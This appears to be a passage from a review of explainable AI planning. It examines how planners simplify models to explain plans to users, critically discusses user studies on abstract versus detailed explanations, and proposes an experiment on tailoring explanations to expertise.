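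Even a sound model can make the user too optimistic. In the simplified kitchen, the robot needs only a whisk, so the user might buy one and then find that the gripper can't hold it. Sreedharan and colleagues require the system to tell the user that the model is a simplification and, where possible, how it differs from the real one. The user can then ask about the gripper.

A system also can't use determinization to explain why a robot isn't more reliable. Determinization assumes perfect luck, so the robot either can reach the goal or can't, and the probability of success is always 0 or 1. If the real probability is 75%, the simplified model gives 100%, and the system has to leave the randomness in to explain the difference.

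### Showing the user a run that fails

The simplified model may still be too much for the user to reason through, so the system adds a witness, which is information that demonstrates the criterion. For the cake, the witness is an imagined run in which the robot tries to make the batter and gets stuck at the mixing step because it has no whisk. The complete answer is the criterion, the simplified model and the witness.

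Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of witness. A proof shows that the criterion must hold, but complete proofs are rarely readable, so published systems usually skip steps. An example is a plan or a single run, as in the kitchen. A counterfactual is a changed situation in which the criterion would fail, such as the same kitchen with a whisk.

An example is easy to follow but is weak evidence. One failed attempt at a cake doesn't exclude other recipes, and the user can't see that every route requires mixing without the model. When costs are random, an example can also mislead. The researchers suggest explaining a high cost by showing a run that exceeds the threshold. But a policy that averages 50 minutes may sometimes take 70, so a 70-minute run wouldn't show that the average exceeds an hour.

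### Finding the simplest model

The most thorough method is to try every sequence of transformations and keep the model with the lowest effort. This quickly becomes impractical, because the number of sequences grows exponentially and the system has to solve a planning problem for each one. The framework's stratified search saves time by fixing the order:

1. Start with a model that keeps only the fluents in the goal.
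2. Restore fluents until the criterion holds, trying smaller sets first.
3. Among the successful models with the fewest fluents, choose the one with the lowest effort.
4. Try determinization, then decomposition, then local approximation, and keep each change if the criterion still holds.

Projection comes first because every deleted fluent halves the number of possible states.

In the kitchen, the search starts with only "the cake is baked". Baking then requires nothing, so the cake is possible and the criterion fails. The cake is still possible if the system restores only "there is batter", because mixing needs no whisk, or only "the robot has a whisk", because baking needs no batter. With both restored, the cake is impossible. It remains impossible even if mixing never goes wrong, and batter is also impossible when the system makes it the goal. The robot can now explain briefly that batter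 requires mixing, mixing requires a whisk, and there is no whisk.

The last step, local approximation, would ruin this answer if the system applied it as written. The robot can't get a whisk, so mixing by hand is as unreachable as using the industrial mixer, and the step deletes both. In the remaining model, batter is impossible, but the whisk no longer appears. This model passes the test, and a solver would finish with it almost instantly. Solver time measures how easy a model is to check, so a model can score well even if the reason has disappeared from it. For their study with participants, the researchers used a version that works backwards from the goal and drops only actions that can't contribute to it. That version would keep the whisk, but also the industrial mixer.

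The fixed order may also miss the simplest model overall. The model with the fewest fluents doesn't always require the least effort, and the search never returns to projection after changing the goal.

### Results on standard problems

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on 63 problems, most of them from planning competitions held in 2006 and 2008. They included only problems that their solvers could handle within 30 minutes.

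| Domain (number of problems) | Question about | Description size, before and after | Solver time, before and after | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (5) | Cost | 67.4 → 25.4 | 1.65 s → 1.22 s | 97 s |
| Elevators (12) | Cost | 75.4 → 7.9 | 58.01 s → 1.09 s | 10 s |
| Zenotravel (5) | Cost | 81.0 → 26.2 | 534.06 s → 1.26 s | 11,357 s |
| Bottleneck (12) | Impossibility | 145.0 → 116.3 | 60.38 s → 1.62 s | 56 s |
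| Blocksworld with a limited horizon (5) | Probability | 115.0 → 63.2 | 1.03 s → 0.88 s | 6,477 s |
| Drive (15) | Probability | 421.5 → 51.0 | 0.06 s → 0.13 s | 1 s |
| Exploding Blocksworld (9) | Probability | 77.4 → 19.1 | 53.59 s → 0.17 s | 12 s |

The descriptions became shorter in every domain, and solver time fell in all but one. Some of the time reductions were large, such as from nearly nine minutes to just over a second in Zenotravel. But the researchers used a separate planner for problems without randomness, so part of the speedup may come from switching planners after determinization.

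The two measures of effort often give different results. The Bottleneck descriptions shrank by only a fifth, but the solver became 37 times faster. The Drive descriptions shrank by 88%, but the solver took twice as long, though both times are tiny. This makes it hard to know which measure to trust when judging how much easier a model has become for a person.

Finding the simplified model took over three hours on average in Zenotravel and almost two in the limited version of Blocksworld. Most of that time presumably went into testing the criterion on one set of fluents after another, since applying the transformations took little time. Decomposition took between 1 and 22 seconds because the system has to find landmarks, and each of the other transformations took less than a hundredth of a second in the domains reported.

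The questions were also artificial, since every cost question used a threshold of 5 and every probability question used a threshold of 1. If a user asked about a threshold much closer to the best achievable value, the system would have less room to simplify before the answer changed.

### Adding facts or removing detail

HELM adds facts to a presumed user model until the foil fails, while the 2025 framework removes detail from the system's model as long as the answer still holds. In practice, however, the first stage of its stratified search also starts with a nearly empty model and restores fluents. The two methods therefore choose the same facts if nothing is random, the question is the same, every fluent outside the goal is uncertain, and the lowest-cost explanation also has the fewest fluents. The novice's foil from the rover example meets these conditions, so if the 2025 framework considers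 only that foil, it restores only "the battery is above 75%", as HELM does.

The answers differ for a broader question, such as why the rover needs four steps to get a rock sample. HELM can refute the novice's two-step foil with the battery fluent alone. But in a model with only that fluent and the goal, it would still seem possible to get the sample in two steps, by resetting and sampling. To show that no plan takes fewer than four steps, the system must also restore "the rover is at the lander" and "the rover is at w1". The explanation is longer, but the user learns why every shorter plan fails.

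HELM and the 2025 framework also treat prior knowledge differently. If the designer of a HELM lattice assumes that everybody knows cakes need batter, the robot only has to explain the whisk. The 2025 framework presents the whole simplified model, including the part about batter. Sreedharan and colleagues describe their setting as model reconciliation with a user who has no previous information about the model, and they leave minimizing the amount of new information to future work. HELM is probably better for a user who lacks one fact. The framework is more useful to users who know the facts but are lost in a long or uncertain plan, because it can shorten the task and remove the randomness.

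The method of Krarup and colleagues removes detail for the opposite purpose, to make the user's alternative as good as the original plan. Similarly, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (2022) describes a search for model changes that would produce the behaviour an observer expected. In the kitchen example, such a method would delete the whisk requirement and, because a cake then becomes possible, name the whisk in its explanation. The 2025 framework also names the whisk, but because it can't delete that requirement without changing the answer.

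### One measure for users of different skill

Solver time assigns one number to each model, so everyone who asks the same question gets the same explanation. This is fine if people differ only in speed. Suppose that user $u$'s effort is some increasing function $g_u$ of solver time:

$$\mathrm{Comp}_u(\mathcal{M}, \kappa) = g_u\big(\mathrm{Comp}_{\mathrm{sys}}(\mathcal{M}, \kappa)\big)$$

Then every user ranks the models in the same order, from easiest to hardest, even though a novice takes longer than an expert.

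People may also find different things hard. If a question can be answered using either a model with two steps that involve probabilities or one with eight steps that don't, a statistician might find the first easier and an experienced cook the second. No single measure can rank the models correctly for both. A designer could weight randomness and plan length differently for each type of user, but would need data to set the weights. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* makes a similar point, that a systematic approach would need a correct model of people's ability to draw inferences. Krarup and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this ability depends on the user's understanding, patience and willingness to work at the problem, and that it can change as the user thinks about a plan.

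A system that minimized only time could also miss changes that help people understand. In the classification experiment in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, grouping similar details made people more accurate but not significantly faster. People were faster when the explanation also left out irrelevant details.

An expert may not want the simplest model. A system could give each user the most detailed model they can check in, say, a minute, but it would need to know how quickly the user reasons. It can't infer this from the user's foil, because a careless expert can propose the same plan as a novice. The system could start an unfamiliar user with the simplest model and offer to restore detail.

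## What studies with people show

Solver time and the number of changes to a user's model are only guesses about what people find hard. Researchers have tested simplified explanations with people in a few experiments. Most compare a simpler explanation with a fuller one among participants with similar initial knowledge, so they provide more evidence about simplification than about expertise.

### A puzzle with hidden rules

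HELM assumes that people find an abstract model easier to work with than a detailed one. In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues tested this by having 28 students play a version of Sokoban in which the player must turn on a switch before pushing a box to its target. The students knew which actions they could take, but not what the actions did or required. They had five minutes to finish.

Whenever a student made an invalid move, the program treated the moves so far as a foil and explained why it failed. Half the students saw the full state of the game, all the preconditions and the whole model, while the other half saw an abstract version of the same information. Afterwards, the students filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire in which people rate six kinds of workload and then weight them by choosing between pairs. In the table, the six weighted scores add up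 to the total workload, and a higher score is worse.

| Average | Full explanations | Abstract explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 200.9 s | 163.5 s |
| Total workload | 10.15 | 8.43 |
| Mental demand | 2.90 | 1.41 |
| Frustration | 2.50 | 2.19 |
| Time pressure | 1.93 | 1.72 |
| Effort | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| Performance | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| Physical demand | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The students with abstract explanations finished 19% faster and reported a lower workload, mostly because they scored lower on mental demand. They scored higher on physical demand and on performance, where a high score means that they thought they had done badly. That is odd, since they were the faster group. The weighting may partly explain these higher scores, because a student who gives less weight to mental demand has to give more to something else.

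The evidence is limited. With 14 students in each group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Sreedharan and colleagues call the difference between the groups significant, but they report no significance test and no measure of how much the students varied. A few unusually quick students could account for the 37-second difference.

The experiment also left out HELM's lattice search. To keep waiting times equal for the two groups, the program randomly picked one of the failed preconditions and built the abstract model from its predicate. In theory, any such predicate refutes the foil, so the students got valid explanations, but not necessarily optimal ones, and the search might have done better.

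A bigger difference from HELM's setting is that there was no plan for the students to question. They were working out unknown rules, so many of their invalid moves were probably experiments rather than plans they expected to work. The study tests whether short feedback helps people learn a puzzle, but not whether the feedback should depend on expertise, because none of the students knew the rules in advance.

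### Faster answers, but not clearly better ones

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the 2025 simplification framework with a much larger group, 180 people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Everyone read a dialogue in which a travel planner estimates how long a trip will take, and a user asks why the trip can't take less than an hour. The planner answers by describing a model of the trip and showing one example run.

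One group of 30 saw the full model, and another saw a model with all four kinds of simplification. The remaining four groups each saw a model with one kind left out. Participants then chose from five suggestions for speeding up the trip, two of which were correct. In each group, the two fastest people with all the answers right earned a $5 bonus. The researchers excluded anyone who took more than 15 minutes or failed a question about the instructions.

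| Model shown | Length (characters) | People kept, out of 30 | Correct | Average time of those correct | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 27 | 22 (81%) | 238 s | 85% |
| No determinization | 1,805 | 27 | 23 (85%) | 281 s | 81% |
| No local approximation | 2,274 | 27 | 24 (89%) | 370 s | 81% |
| No decomposition | 2,429 | 24 | 17 (71%) | 249 s | 67% |
| No projection | 3,211 | 24 | 20 (83%) | 300 s | 67% |
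| Full model | 4,596 | 21 | 18 (86%) | 394 s | 90% |

People with the fully simplified model were 156 seconds faster than people with the full model (p = 0.0004). They were also significantly faster than the groups without local approximation and without projection.

Much of the saving may just be reading time. The full explanation is about 3,100 characters longer, or roughly 500 words, which take a little over two minutes to read at a typical 240 words a minute. Less reading is useful, but it doesn't mean the reasoning became easier.

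Irrelevant actions seem to slow people down by more than the time it takes to read about them, based on a comparison of two groups whose texts were similar in length. Without local approximation, the model included actions that had nothing to do with the goal, and people took 370 seconds. Without decomposition, the text was slightly longer because the example run continued to boarding, but people took only 249 seconds. The classification experiment in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* also suggests this.

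The results for accuracy are much less favourable. Among participants who remained after exclusions, 86% were right with the full model and 81% with the simplified one. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a drastic fall in the number of correct answers, from 22 with the simplified model to 18 with the full one, but the full-model group also had fewer people left.

The paper combines two reasons for dropping out, running out of time and skimming the instructions. The nine people missing from the full-model group are evidence for simplification only if they ran out of time. Even if all nine count as failures, the comparison is 60% against 73%, a difference that could easily be chance with 30 people in each group.

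The group without decomposition, which had to follow the trip all the way to boarding, had the lowest accuracy. Sreedharan and colleagues think that reasoning about a longer sequence led people to wrong conclusions. That is plausible, but the group had only 24 people, so this difference could also be due to chance.

### What people say they prefer

The full model also had the highest satisfaction, at 90%. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that its length may have impressed people even though it slowed them down, and they warn that satisfaction may be a poor measure of whether an explanation works. The full model's lead over the fully simplified one is tiny (19 of 21 people satisfied, against 23 of 27), so it is safer to conclude only that people didn't clearly prefer the simplified version.

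In 2019, Sreedharan and colleagues had found a preference for short explanations when they tested their method for impossible goals, which names the first subgoal out of reach. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them a dialogue about delivering a package. In one version, Bob proposes a convoluted route using several trucks and a train, and Alice asks him to send the package by plane. Bob explains that the trucks have limited fuel. The participants then chose how he should continue:

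- He says that the package can't reach the airport.
- He says this and also describes one plan that fails.
- He describes three plans that fail, without naming the subgoal.

The researchers excluded six of the 45 participants for failing a control question. Of the 39 who remained, 37 (94.8%) chose one of the first two answers, and 20 chose the subgoal alone. If people had picked at random, about 26 would have chosen one of the first two, so the preference is real. But the list of failed plans was a weak alternative, since Alice would have had to work out what the failures had in common.

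The second study used a single failed plan instead of the list of three. The paper reports that 75.4% of 60 participants wanted an answer that named the subgoal, and 44.2% wanted the subgoal and the failed plan together. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 60, but they fit 46 and 27 people out of 61, which is probably the correct total. That total would mean 19 people chose the subgoal alone and 15 chose the failed plan alone.

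About three quarters of the participants (46 of 61) therefore wanted to hear about the subgoal. However, two of the three answers included it, so random choices would have produced 67%, and the observed share is not reliably higher. The second study is therefore weak evidence for naming the subgoal. It also doesn't support keeping explanations as short as possible, because the most popular answer was the longest.

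Both studies measured which answer people liked, not whether the answer helped them understand. Neither tested how HELM selects facts, because Bob mentioned the fuel limit in every case.

Psychologists have found that people often like detail even when it explains nothing more. In one pair of experiments, 61 people read a made-up newspaper report about a landslide, and another 61 read about a poor strawberry harvest. They rated three explanations of the event. For the landslide, one explanation gave exact causes, such as a slope of 37 degrees, and another called the slope steep. The third added irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the soil, to the exact causes. People gave the vague explanation the lowest rating in both experiments. The irrelevant facts did not lower the ratings, although people agreed that these facts had little to do with what happened.

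The preference for precision disappeared when the precise terms were obscure. In a later experiment, one explanation for a warehouse fire was ethyl chloride and another was "a highly flammable material". Across 12 such events, the plainer explanations had an average rating of 82.5 and the precise ones 68.2. This supports the idea behind HELM, that the right level of detail depends on what the listener knows. But the experiment didn't compare different kinds of listeners, so it doesn't show whether chemists would have preferred "ethyl chloride".

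The experiments with irrelevant facts are closer to what HELM does, because projection removes facts rather than making them vaguer. In two of the three sets, people rated explanations with irrelevant facts about as highly as those without. In the other set, the average rating fell from 76 to 70. So irrelevant facts may lower people's opinion of an explanation only slightly, even when people take longer to read it.

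People may also want more than a list of differences between plans. In the 2021 study that collected questions about plans, Krarup and colleagues answered by showing two plans side by side and highlighting the actions that differed, but participants wanted deeper explanations of the differences. Krarup and colleagues suggest showing why each action was needed and removing whatever the two plans have in common, so that an explanation could be deeper without including everything.

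### How people explain plans themselves

If people naturally simplify a problem when they explain it, that is some reason for a system to do the same. Krarup and colleagues (2026) found simplifications in 151 (94%) of the 160 explanations their 20 participants wrote.

This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted a participant's reason as a simplification whenever it matched a detail of the formal problem. A high percentage was therefore likely as long as people mentioned features of the task. For example, one participant wrote that a rover's second route took longer because it included an extra drive. The researchers classed this as a description and not a cause, but still counted it as a simplification that removed the time driving takes.

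A more demanding test is whether removing the detail would make the two plans equally good. Of the 265 simplifications, 159 passed this test, and 127 of those did so without making the original plan better or worse. Another 58 only reduced the difference between the plans, and 48 did not reduce it at all. In a task about a satellite, for example, many people blamed the extra time on switching on and calibrating a second instrument. But the satellite could do this while doing other things, so the extra steps caused no delay. A system that imitated human explanations too closely would copy such mistakes.

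Krarup and colleagues had expected people to give a single reason, but only 71 of the 151 explanations contained one simplification, while 43 contained two and 37 contained three or more. HELM always answers a single complete foil with one fluent, so its answers may be shorter than people's. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the differences participants had to explain can have several causes.

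The participants included engineers, a data scientist, a carer and a therapist, and the researchers saw no notable difference between their explanations. This result is weak evidence against adapting to expertise. Everyone had just read the same complete, plain-language description of each task, so an engineer had little advantage over a therapist. With 20 participants, the study could also reveal only the largest differences between occupations.

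### Fitting the explanation to the person

In 2023, Vasileiou and Yeoh tested explanations fitted to a user's vocabulary. They asked 120 people on Prolific to imagine supervising a robot as it explored a grid. The robot sent some data that the supervisor hadn't asked for, and then explained why. To control which terms people knew, the researchers replaced some of the terms in the explanation with random Greek letters and told each participant what one, two or three of the letters meant.

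Half of each group received an explanation that used only the letters they knew, and the other half received the standard one. Everyone then rated seven statements about the explanation, such as "I am satisfied with the robot's explanation about how it behaved", on a five-point scale. The table shows the average of the seven ratings.

| Letters the participant knew | Fitted explanation | Standard explanation | Statements with a significant difference |
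|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.87 | 2.48 | 7 of 7 |
| Two | 4.16 | 2.65 | 7 of 7 |
| Three | 3.48 | 2.79 | 3 of 7 |

People clearly preferred explanations without unfamiliar symbols. The advantage was smaller for those who knew three letters, mostly because they gave the fitted explanation lower ratings. Vasileiou and Yeoh suggest that personalization may matter less as vocabulary grows. Alternatively, people who have just learned three arbitrary symbols may find it tiring to read an explanation full of them. In that case, the Greek letters would have caused the drop, and we could conclude little from it about real experts, who have used their terms for years.

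The study's main strength is that the researchers controlled what each participant knew, so differences in education or ability are unlikely to explain the results. Its main weakness is that it measured only opinions. Participants rated how confident they were that they could explain the robot's behaviour to somebody else, but nobody asked them to. In the 2025 experiment, satisfaction predicted speed poorly, so high ratings may not mean that people understood more.

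Soni and colleagues' study of the rescue robot did include a quiz, and people who received personalised messages scored higher on it. But both studies compared an explanation fitted to the user with one meant for everybody. Neither tested an explanation fitted to somebody else, which is what users get when a system misjudges their expertise.

COMPASS adapts a language model's explanations to AI experts, domain experts and non-experts. Vázquez and colleagues asked people from different backgrounds which of these audiences each explanation was for. In the construction task, 49.8% of the answers were correct. In a second task, about agriculture, people recognised 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23.3% of those for non-experts, which is worse than guessing among three audiences. Readers may therefore not recognise that an explanation was written for novices. This study also does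 not show what happens when an explanation suits the wrong audience.

### When help for novices gets in the way of experts

Research on teaching provides the best evidence that a mismatch between guidance and expertise can do harm. The expertise reversal effect occurs when guidance that helps beginners doesn't help more knowledgeable learners, or even holds them back. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, strong support reduces the load on a beginner's working memory, but people who already know the material may learn better with less support. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) traces this research to the mid-1990s and connects it to 1960s studies of how the best teaching method depends on the student.

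In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Their analysis supports the effect, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*.

Most such studies compare people who already differ in knowledge and may also differ in other ways. Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, avoided this problem by giving some of their 93 students expertise in the subject before teaching all of them with or without additional explanations. The reversal appeared when students applied what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. A study of plan explanations that tested only recall might therefore miss the effect.

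In teaching, novices do better with more guidance. This is compatible with HELM giving less informed users a model with fewer facts, because a novice may need fewer facts but more help in seeing what follows from them. An explanation for the novice who wants the rover to drive straight to the rock could give only the battery threshold but walk through the failed plan step by step. An engineer might need just the threshold and find the walkthrough tedious. None of the experiments on plan explanations varied guidance and detail separately.

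The teaching studies measure what people learn from a lesson, while a mission controller may only need to decide whether to approve a plan. A few redundant sentences would probably waste some of an expert's time and patience, but there is no direct evidence that they would make the expert's decision worse.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have given both novices and experts plan explanations at different levels of detail and checked whether each group did better with the level meant for it. The Sokoban experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could teach half of the players the rules beforehand, then give half of each group abstract explanations and the other half full ones. If $T$ is the average time to finish, the quantity of interest is

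$$(T_{\text{novice, full}} - T_{\text{novice, abstract}}) - (T_{\text{expert, full}} - T_{\text{expert, abstract}})$$

A value near zero would mean that abstraction helps both groups equally, so the system could give everyone the simpler explanation without estimating their expertise. A large positive value would mean that novices benefit more. Experts would be worse off with abstract explanations only if the second bracket were negative, and misjudging a user's expertise would then do harm.

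The experiment would need many more participants than the original, because measuring a difference between two differences takes about four times as many as measuring a single difference of the same size with the same precision. Even the single difference needed more than 28 students. The researchers should also test whether players can solve a new puzzle afterwards, because a short time could reflect either quick reading or good understanding.
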